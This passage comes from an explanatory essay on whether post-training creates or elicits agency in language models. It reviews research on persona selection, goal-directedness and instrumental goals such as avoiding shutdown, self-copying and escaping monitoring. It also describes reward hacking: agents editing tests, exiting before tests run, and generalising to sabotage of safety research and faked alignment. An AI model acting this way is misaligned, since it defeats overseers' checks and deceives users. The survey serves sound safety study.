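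It does organise these findings well. Yue and colleagues used problems that base models could often solve in a few hundred attempts, and found that reinforcement learning amplified existing abilities. Abdulsalam and colleagues made sure that models had the component skills but could not yet combine them, and found that training produced new combinations. Results are weaker when a component skill is missing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising basic skills helps little on harder tasks that need unfamiliar ones. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models trained on chess with detailed feedback about each move still levelled off far below expert strength, apparently because pretraining had given them a poor understanding of the game.

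Rewarding partial progress can get training started when complete successes are too rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that produced a target phrase about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only exact matches earned a reward, but rewarding attempts by how close they came raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that reinforcement learning only selects existing behaviour, but a model with a 0.5% success rate would almost certainly produce the phrase within 1,000 attempts. The result is better evidence of how quickly training can make rare behaviour common.

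Agents also get new information from the results of their own actions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone mostly changes how likely a model is to do things it can already do, and that new abilities come from combining reward with search, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues had suggested interaction over many turns as a way past the limit they found.

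*KARL* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It trained tool-using agents by reinforcement learning and found that they did better however many attempts they were allowed, not just when they had one. After one round, 37.2% of previously unsolved tasks had become partly solved, and none of the solved ones had become unsolved. Luck may account for some of the 37.2%, since an agent that rarely solves a task can fail every attempt in one test and succeed once in the next, but it wouldn't explain the improvement at every number of attempts.

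Nearly all these results concern small or medium-sized open models, and several use artificial tasks. The companies behind the leading agents train much larger models, for longer and on more varied tasks, and outsiders can't test most of those agents' base models over thousands of attempts. A stronger base model might have more to elicit, or longer training might add more to it. Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, so their paper doesn't prove that today's agents contain nothing new.

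### Fifty ordinary steps

A long series of ordinary steps can add up to conduct that the base model would almost never produce. So the defender's conclusion doesn't follow, even if the elicitation camp is right about every step an agent takes.

Imagine an agent that keeps running into obstacles. After each one, the base model is equally likely to continue the text with another attempt or with somebody giving up. Both are perfectly human things to write. Training then makes another attempt more likely. The table shows how often the agent would persist through 50 obstacles in a row:

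| Chance of trying again after each obstacle | Chance of persisting through all 50 in one run | Chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 10¹² |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 60% | almost certain |

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. They assume that each choice is independent, which is too simple. A base model that has just written about someone who tried again 20 times might well continue the text as if that person were stubborn, which would make long runs much more common than one in 10¹⁵. The calculation also assumes that only one sequence of choices counts.

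Still, the example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same system. At the level of single steps, training has only elicited a behavior the base model already had, since the base model tried again half the time. But a pass@k test of the whole run would show that only the trained model can complete it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on reasoning makes the model better at simple sub-tasks until it can complete long solutions that were absent from the base model.

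A grader that rewarded only complete runs could never produce the change in the table, because it would have no successes to reinforce. But developers can start with tasks that contain two or three obstacles, then move to longer ones. An agent that learns to try again on short tasks may carry the habit to long ones.

The predictor argument holds only if the agent's conduct as a whole is humanlike, not just each step. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators relies on output that is hard to tell from a person's, and very few people try again after nearly every one of 50 failures. Persistence can still be useful, and the owner of the shop program would want an agent that keeps looking for the bug. She would be less pleased if it kept looking for ways around a locked file, even though each of those attempts might also resemble something a person once wrote.

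### Byrnes's either-or

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that we shouldn't count on future models getting nearly all their ability from imitation, even if today's models do. "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. By "ruthless", he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it serves the system's ends, with no concern for who gets hurt.

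Byrnes starts by observing that an AI able to build innovative companies or invent new sciences couldn't be choosing its actions so well by chance. He thinks only two explanations for such success work in practice. The AI might imitate skilled humans, or it might want certain results and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

A system that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, since most of the people it imitates aren't, but a system that searches for results will use any means available unless somebody has found a way to prevent it. In his example, such a system would turn the rule that lying is bad into a rule that getting caught lying is bad.

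He therefore sees two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their power mainly from imitation and never go far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, so developers eventually reach superintelligence with some other design that optimises for results. In the second, developers find a way to take language models that far, which also requires optimising for results. In both cases, he argues, the system will be ruthless by default unless researchers first invent a way to avoid it.

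Byrnes expects that reinforcement learning brings out what was already there, and thinks today's language models get their abilities "almost entirely" from imitation. He cites Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and Arcuschin in support. His argument therefore offers some reassurance about current models but almost none about later ones. One commenter on his post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so these papers might soon be out of date. Experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, published after the post, strengthen this objection, though their setup was much simpler than a commercial model's training.

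The same commenter questioned whether imitation has the limit Byrnes describes, arguing that people invented writing, so a perfect imitation of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which we seal millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they develop new fields of science, then further fields based on those. He thinks current models can imitate a person as they are today, and the same person after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between. A system in the box would have to keep updating itself and would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that it would have to choose ideas by whether they work, and that over time this selection would dilute what it had learned from people.

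The recent successes of language models in research mathematics don't refute him, because his test requires much more than solving problems somebody has posed.

The strongest replies accept that capable systems will pursue results but dispute that this must make them ruthless. People pursue results too, and their social instincts usually restrain them. A model that starts by imitating humans might likewise keep human-like aims as it gets better at achieving them. Another commenter expected developers to keep training a model's character throughout its later learning, and thought it more than 50% likely that this would preserve its good character. He added that people often reinforce their values by interpreting new experiences through them, and that a model might do the same.

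Byrnes doubts that this would survive unlimited learning without human input. But in most commercial training, unlike in his sealed box, developers choose the tasks, can stop at any time and can mix in whatever character training they like. The reply is therefore more convincing for the next few generations of agents than for a system that has taught itself for centuries. It also depends on the character training rewarding good conduct and not just the appearance of it.

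A third commenter asked how we know that imitation and consequentialism are the only two options. Someone answered that, after decades of research, they are still the only methods known to work. But the commenter who favoured character training pointed out that people also learn a lot from being surprised by things they weren't looking for, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Current agents also don't fit neatly into Byrnes's either-or, because they combine a great deal of imitation with a growing amount of optimisation for results. The either-or is about systems that get nearly all their power from one of the two. An agent could be far from superintelligent, have learned every step from people, and still pursue a result through 50 obstacles when almost any person would have stopped.

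## Who has the goal: the network, the character it plays or the whole system?

An agent that keeps working until the shop's twelve tests pass is goal-directed under the working definition, but it is less clear what has the goal. It might be the network, a character the network writes, or only the whole system of model, scaffold and instructions. People on both sides of the argument about prediction often answer this question with a bad inference.

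### Parts and wholes

A system can have a goal that none of its parts has. A burglar wants the jewels, for example, even though no neuron in his brain does. Some defenders therefore commit the fallacy of composition when they reason that the network only predicts tokens, the scaffold is an ordinary program, and neither has goals, so a system built from the two has none.

Critics can make the opposite mistake, the fallacy of division, by assuming that a goal of the whole system must also be a goal of its parts. A chain of shoe shops can pursue profit even if its cashiers care only about their wages and its tills have no goals at all. Similarly, the fact that an agent worked all night to get the tests to pass doesn't show that the network wants them to pass.

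A network inside an agent may have goals of its own, even though the agent's having goals doesn't prove it. Some properties do carry over between parts and wholes. For example, a machine made entirely of metal parts is a metal machine. Finding out whether a particular network has goals requires evidence about how that system behaves.

### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on behaviour. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

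Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 30%. But if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing left gives it a 70% chance. A mouse that is after the cheese will then start choosing left once it has had time to learn about the ice, even though the cheese is usually on the right, while a mouse that only has a habit of going right will keep choosing right.

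The same method can distinguish an end from a means. If the experimenters made the cheese independent of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no more reason to adjust to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The shop owner could similarly tell her agent that she will delete the twelve tests and check the totals by hand. If the agent then repairs the code, passing the tests was probably a means, but if it edits the tests anyway, passing them looks more like the end.

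Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat fails the test for agency, because it would still switch on the heater in the cold if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because its parameters are fixed and it would need retraining to adapt.

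Language models complicate this verdict because a model with fixed parameters can still respond to what it reads. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person in words that an action now has different consequences. People can now do this with a coding agent too. The four systems in the shop example therefore need two separate checks:

| System | Adapts within a run | Adapts through retraining |
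|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No, because it never receives the results of its text | Only to the documents it has to predict |
| Auto-GPT | Yes, though unreliably, because the loop returns results | Very little, because OpenAI trained the model on ratings of replies and not on results in this loop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No, because it gives one answer and the run ends | Yes, because a grader that accepted different results would have produced a different model |
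| Codex CLI | Yes | Yes |

With GPT-3, the most we can find is a training process that aims at accurate prediction, as the predictor argument claims. In the other systems, training affects which results the model tends to aim for, while adaptation within a run lets the system get round obstacles that nobody foresaw. If the editing tool began saving changes to a copy of the shop program instead of the real file, R1 would never detect the problem. Codex CLI would receive the same two failures after every repair and would probably investigate the cause.

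### Where to draw the boundary

Kenton and colleagues also show that looking at only one part of a system can hide its goal. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts: a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only to predict accurately, so an analyst who treated it as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Treating the actor and the critic as one agent avoids this mistake.

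The critic really is just a predictor, so this is the fallacy of composition in an actual AI design.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of the test depends on how the analyst describes the system. Leaving a variable out of the description can change which of the remaining variables look like decisions or goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this dependence its main argument, and concludes that we find a different agent depending on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the network alone, the only actions are probabilities for the next token. If we include the scaffold, the actions are commands that change files. If we also include OpenAI's training process, the system can adapt over months.

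Another problem is that when a person and a robot want the same outcome, the method in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it. In the shop example, the method would treat the owner and her coding agent as one agent for as long as both wanted a working program. The two are separate, but they can have the same goal, so the fact that the user supplied it doesn't prove that the system lacks it.

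*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the network from the program around it. It argues that connecting the two turns prediction into control, whereas in brains prediction is a byproduct of control. On this account, the network supplies the know-how, and the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the two together.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do. He called this the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, even though they can't trace the electricity through its circuits. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their test could be read as a more precise version of Dennett's idea or as an alternative to it.

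Taking this stance commits us to a prediction, which may be wrong. If we say that Codex CLI wants the tests to pass, we should expect it to look for another way to make them pass when the first is blocked. It also outputs likely tokens, but knowing that wouldn't help the owner much in guessing what it will do about a locked file. The stance would have misled her about OpenAI's original Codex model, which wrote worse code when the prompt contained bugs.

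The stance doesn't commit us to saying that the system is conscious or has feelings, or that a sentence somewhere in the network states the goal. It also doesn't identify which part of the system has the goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents*, uses the term "functional agency" to distinguish this kind of agency from anything a system might experience.

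*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) warns that describing language models as agents, though a useful shortcut, can obscure how they work. An example from Marks and colleagues shows how. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct. It then began its reply with "No", called the sum incorrect, and reversed itself a line later. Marks and colleagues think the model had a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. An observer looking for a motive might instead suspect a lie.

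### The character as the owner of the goal

On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Marks and colleagues give a more specific account of where an assistant's goals are. According to their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. People who use Claude or a similar product are mostly dealing with this character.

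The Assistant is a different kind of thing from the network that writes it. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one story by making a man named David secretly want the job that a former colleague had asked him to recommend her for. Marks and colleagues think we can talk about the Assistant's goals the same way we talk about David's.

This goes further than the simulator view of base models, because it means that even a trained product works largely by writing a character. Several results fit this claim. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began writing that it wanted to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This is easier to explain if training changed how the network represents the sort of character who writes such code, rather than only changing a coding habit. The wider change didn't appear when the training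 requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which also fits, since a helpful character might write insecure code if asked to.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network by breaking its activity down into "features", patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this broader misbehaviour. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

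In another example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model almost certainly got the idea from its pretraining text.

Marks and colleagues expect networks to reuse characters in this way because it is easier than building a new source of agency. They compare it to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. But they note that reinforcement learning can also produce agency with no human character behind it, as it did in AlphaZero. They think much longer post-training would give this more opportunities to happen in language models.

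### An operating system, a router or a mask

If the persona selection model were complete, we could predict everything an assistant did by understanding the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues don't claim it is complete, and they describe a range of views about what else might shape an assistant's behavior.

At one end of the range of views, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no preferences about what they do. Post-training might add something simple, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but all the goals belong to the characters.

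At the other end is the view that the network is an agent and the Assistant is a mask it wears. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who could have the prince call for higher pay for actors. The comparison is imperfect because the actor is human, while the network's goals might be nothing like ours. In an extreme situation, this agent could drop the Assistant and pursue its own goals openly.

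The router view, which lies between these, is that training has added a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to search its characters for one that holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then work towards keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters had that goal.

In a more worrying example from Marks and colleagues, a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the user is still deceived.

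Inspecting the characters one by one would therefore miss this kind of deception. However, Marks and colleagues expect a router to be less sophisticated than the characters. Its goal would probably be easy to guess from the training, and it might not work in unfamiliar situations.

They also consider whether the story around the Assistant could have a direction of its own. A network trained on many novels might write the Assistant as a decent character who gradually becomes corrupt, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant wouldn't have planned this, so its initial personality wouldn't reveal it.

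### The coin-flip experiment

One way to look for an agent behind the mask is to run the model without the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. As a base model might, it continued the request as though it were a line in a programmer's notebook file, filling in the file's technical settings rather than writing a poem. They say this is typical, and count it against the stronger versions of the mask view, because one might expect a network with its own goals to pursue them outside conversations too.

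Their coin-flip experiment gave a different result. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant finding the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Earlier testing had shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the dice task. Here it had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. A fair coin should come up heads half the time, but the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

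They repeated this with 50 inputs, pairing each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it disliked, and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The trained model consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability. The base model it came from stayed at around 50%.

Swapping the sides of the coin changes what follows from writing "heads", so it is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*. The trained model's output changed with the swap, so the model wasn't just favoring the word "heads". Something added in post-training was affecting text outside the Assistant's own lines.

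If a model's text reflects the Assistant's preferences even when the Assistant isn't speaking, it is hard to say what is responsible. On the mask view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. On the story view, it has learned to write situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters.

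A general tendency to avoid writing anything that leads to harmful text might also explain at least some of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one of them dull, would help separate this tendency from a broader preference about what happens next.

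Researchers have also compared the features of networks before and after post-training, and found that most concepts carry over. Marks and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Across such studies, the new features often concerned refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the formatting of conversations.

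A small share of features can still have a large effect on behaviour, just as brakes do in a car despite being a small share of its parts. Features that a network learns from scratch in post-training may also be harder to interpret with current methods, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence for choosing between the views, and they say they are "genuinely uncertain" which is right. They do conclude that the coin flips and the new features count against the extreme view that a trained model is still purely a predictor. They hadn't found that their explanatory model became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

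### Do these systems have goals at all?

Some researchers think that none of this amounts to real agency. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue that a genuine agent must have its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning inside itself. They call a system that depends on an engineered workflow merely "agentic", and reserve "agentive" for one whose abilities arise from within.

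Codex CLI falls well short of this standard. The user supplies the goal, the scaffold keeps the history, and OpenAI decides when to train the model again. According to a passage from the paper that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, a fuller kind of agent would keep updating its parameters as it learned from its own experience in use. The agents in the shop example don't do that.

Other definitions are less strict about where the parts of an agent are located. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that agentic systems persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, pursue goals and operate in open environments such as the internet. A network can persist over time only with a scaffold that saves notes for it.

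Xing and colleagues have identified a real difference, but it doesn't show that present systems can't pursue goals. A system can pursue a goal that was set from outside, just as a burglar can work from somebody else's list of addresses. The division between network and scaffold has also been shifting. When developers reward a model for completing long tasks, the network itself learns habits such as checking its work and trying again, which then depend less on the scaffold. The researchers want this to go further. In a comment introducing *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that better agents will come from "models that can harness themselves".

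Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, are doubtful for a different reason. They argue that an agent has to be identifiable as the same thing over time and reasonably consistent in what it does, and that four features of language models get in the way:

- The network keeps no record between calls.
- Its output is partly random.
- Small changes in wording can greatly change what it does.
- It deals with the world only through descriptions in tokens, which may leave things out.

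Scaffolds help with these problems, but Perrier and Bennett don't think they solve them. Saved notes are just more text in the prompt, and the model may contradict them. If two agents share one network and some notes, it is unclear whether there are two agents or one. A single contradictory token can also ruin a plan.

They consider the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a person remains the same person however somebody describes them, and that a company persists because the law keeps treating it as one company. A language model agent has nothing comparable to keep it the same agent. They also conjecture that removing the problem would make these agents less versatile, because the same variability makes them both versatile and unstable.

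Their paper appeared in February 2025, and agents have become much better at staying on a task since then. An agent with an even chance of finishing two days' worth of human work must keep its actions fairly consistent with its goal for most of that work. But such an agent still fails about half the time, so the figure doesn't refute their point about reliability. The figure also covers only one task at a time, so it doesn't show whether an agent would pursue the same aims next week with a different prompt.

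### Are borrowed or unstable goals less dangerous?

A clear advantage of a goal that comes from the prompt is that the user can change it. But during a run, it can do as much damage as any other goal. If an agent deletes a customer database to get a test to pass, the customers' records are gone whether the goal belonged to the network, belonged to the Assistant, or existed only as a sentence in a file.

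Instability is more complicated. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent takes up some harmful aim in one run out of 1,000, and that the aim has an 80% chance of surviving from each session to the next. A scheme that needs 20 further sessions would survive only about 1% of the time:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

In 10,000 runs, we would expect ten harmful aims to appear but only about 0.1 completed schemes. Instability therefore protects against long plans, at least if the agent doesn't write the aim down in notes it reads later. It doesn't prevent harm that takes a single session, and we would expect up to ten cases of that. It also makes testing less informative, because an agent that behaved well in every test may behave differently when somebody words the request another way. Perrier and Bennett present instability as a reason not to trust these agents with high-stakes decisions.

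So the sceptics could be right that these systems lack goals of their own, and the systems could still be dangerous. Ownership does matter for how long a harmful goal would last and what would remove it:

| Source of the goal | What would remove it | Where else it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A different request | Nowhere, unless the scaffold saves it |
| The scaffold, for example a rule to continue until every test passes | A change to the program | In any task that uses the same scaffold |
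| The Assistant's character | Further training, or sometimes a prompt that brings out another character | In many kinds of task, probably in forms that people would recognise |
| A part of the network outside any character | Further training, if anyone detects the goal | Hard to predict, but most likely in situations similar to training |

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why a goal inside the network would be the most serious case. It uses "true agency" only for behaviour organised by a persistent internal state that the surroundings don't fully determine. True agency doesn't require intelligence, since even a bacterium has it, but the paper suggests that an AI system might need to learn by interacting with the physical world to acquire it. A deceptive model with true agency could hide its objective throughout testing and keep it when the prompt changes. Accuracy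 scores and benchmarks wouldn't reveal the objective.

The paper recommends establishing that a system has this property before relying on it, for good or ill. Changing the system's parts in turn can partly establish this. If an unwanted aim disappears when the owner rewrites the prompt, the prompt was probably its source. If the aim remains after she has also replaced the scaffold and asked for a different character, the network is the most likely source.

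## What do controlled experiments show?

Changing an agent's parts one at a time can also show how much of its behavior comes from the loop and how much from training. The four systems in the shop example can't show this because they run on different networks from different years. A difference in behavior between GPT-3 and Codex CLI might come from the network's size or its pretraining data.

### What a clean test needs

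A clean test would put one base model in all four cells of the grid. Researchers would run it as a single reply and in an agent loop, then train a copy on outcomes and run the copy both ways. Suppose they asked each version to repair the shop program and counted how often it changed the tests instead. With invented figures, the result might be:

| | Single reply | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 1% | 3% |
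| **Copy trained on outcomes** | 4% | 30% |

The loop adds 2 percentage points for the base model, and training adds 3 points for single replies. If these effects simply added up, the trained agent would edit the tests 6% of the time. The remaining 24 points come from the combination:

30 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 24

The bottom right cell alone shows that this agent often cheats, but not whether the loop, the training or the combination of the two causes the cheating.

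The researchers would also need a second copy trained on the same tasks with locked tests. Long training might change a model's behaviour even if it never rewarded cheating, and this copy would show by how much. The researchers would have to give the model the same choices in a single reply as in the loop, for example by asking for a patch that may alter any file. Success rates wouldn't show what each version is aiming at, so they would also need a test like Kenton and colleagues', which changes what an action achieves.

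### Base models in a loop

The closest experiment to this grid is by Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They tested 14 base models and the post-trained version of each on tasks that need several rounds of tool calls. They gave the base models a light scaffold, with a simple system prompt and a parser that accepts loosely formatted tool calls.

Across eight of the base models, this scaffold raised the average success rate per attempt on one tool-calling benchmark from 5.6% to 15.6%. The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. These gains relied on abilities the models had already learned in pretraining. On another benchmark, where the base models already succeeded in 44% of attempts, the scaffold made no real difference.

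Post-training had a different effect. Here are the results for the largest Gemma 4 model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 128 attempts at each task:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0% of tasks | 26% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44% |

The post-trained model was far more consistent, in failure as well as success. Yue and colleagues had found the same tradeoff in mathematics, and this result extends it to agents. It is hard to describe a base model as pursuing a goal when it buys the right item on one run and drifts off task on the next. But the post-trained model's consistency could come from a fixed habit rather than a goal, and the experiment didn't test whether the models adapted when their actions had different effects.

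The comparison has other limits as a controlled test. Every task involved many turns, so there is no single-reply condition. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they post-trained these models, so the differences can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The scaffolds also differed, because the post-trained models ran in each benchmark's own scaffold. When Oh and colleagues ran the post-trained models in the light scaffold, they performed worse. Using the same scaffold for both is therefore not entirely neutral, because it can help a base model and hinder its post-trained version.

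Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, had base models repair real software. For each job, the base model continued a work log whose first few steps had been written by a post-trained model. If it tried to submit its work without editing a file, or kept repeating an action, the scaffold gave it one hint. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, six base models succeeded in 4% to 39% of attempts, depending on the model and the scaffold. One of the strongest, MiMo-V2.5, was given eight attempts at each problem and, with one scaffold, solved 82 problems every time.

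A model trained only to predict can evidently do a programmer's work if it is continuing the right document, which is roughly what we would expect from the simulator view. However, training documents have changed since janus described that view. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through pretraining and found that its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced text resembling agents' work logs. That stage also introduced longer documents, so the logs may explain only part of the rise. But a network that learns to predict agents' logs is imitating agents as well as people, which weakens the imitation argument even for some base models.

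### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

Success depends on ability as well as on effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

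Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it averages 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, so a weak model can score 1 while doing the task badly.

Working out what a model could have done is difficult. In the tower task, the model could measure blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that carefully. In other tasks, the model had to think of ways to divide the blocks into two equal towers, or build the towers while some actions went wrong and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

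In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

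The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. A separate test, in which the tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up, produced a similar order except for the Gemini models. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks.

Low effort towards the user's goal might be a sign that a model has another goal, which would weaken any reassurance a defender of the predictor argument could take from it. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. Their experiment measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. It also included no base models for comparison, so it is evidence only about the agent loop, and mostly about models that predate heavy training on outcomes.

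The experiments included some reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. We might expect this from a network that is still continuing a transcript, and it is one of the few places in these experiments where the agent visibly behaves like a text predictor.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square in a grid, and also examined the network's internal state. Performance depended on how hard the route was and held up when irrelevant features of the grid changed, though objects that looked like goals could mislead the model. The internal state contained a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, that state also held information about longer plans,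 but afterwards it held mostly information about the next move.

So the network itself, not just the prompt, contains at least some information about the goal and the route to it. This doesn't settle whether the network has the goal, because it would need a map of the grid just to predict the log of a journey through it accurately. Running the same analysis on the base model would show whether further training built the map or only used one that was already there.

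### Instrumental goals before and after training

Some goals are useful for almost any purpose. Avoiding being switched off, for example, helps a system finish whatever job it has. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and many accounts of how a capable agent could become dangerous include them.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios give a model chances to avoid shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or escape monitoring. Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in many other ways. Hoscilowicz (2026) came closer in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* by running the same scenarios on several versions of one model family, Qwen3.

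Each scenario ended with one of two short additions to the prompt. One told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other required openness and forbade such behaviour. A second model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy:

| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraged, 4B | Forbidden, 4B | Encouraged, 30B | Forbidden, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
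| Base | 66% | 24% | 60% | 25% |
| Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 72% | 4% | 82% | 3% |
| Thinking (trained for long reasoning) | 82% | 10% | 73% | 4% |

The largest effect of post-training here is that models follow instructions more closely. The trained versions produced more of this behaviour than the base models when the prompt encouraged it, and much less when the prompt forbade it. The base models still produced it about a quarter of the time when it was forbidden. Pure prediction offers no protection on this measure, because stories about a machine facing shutdown often continue with the machine resisting.

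When the prompt forbade the behaviour, the Thinking versions showed slightly more of it than the Instruct versions, as we would expect if training for reasoning encouraged instrumental goals. But the difference was about four replies for the smaller model and one for the larger, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few points. There was no neutral prompt, so the results don't show what any version does when the prompt neither encourages nor forbids the behaviour. Each test allowed one reply and no tools, so a model could propose copying itself but couldn't do it.

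### Teaching a model to cheat

In the best-known experiment on the effects of training, published by Anthropic in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses to train its products. A few tricks would pass the tests in these tasks without solving the problem. For example, a program could exit before any test ran, or return an object that compared as equal to everything. To make sure the models discovered the tricks, the researchers either described them in the prompt or added synthetic documents about them to an earlier stage of training.

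The models learned to cheat on coding tests, and they also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training. Marks and colleagues would explain this spread as a change in the character the model plays.

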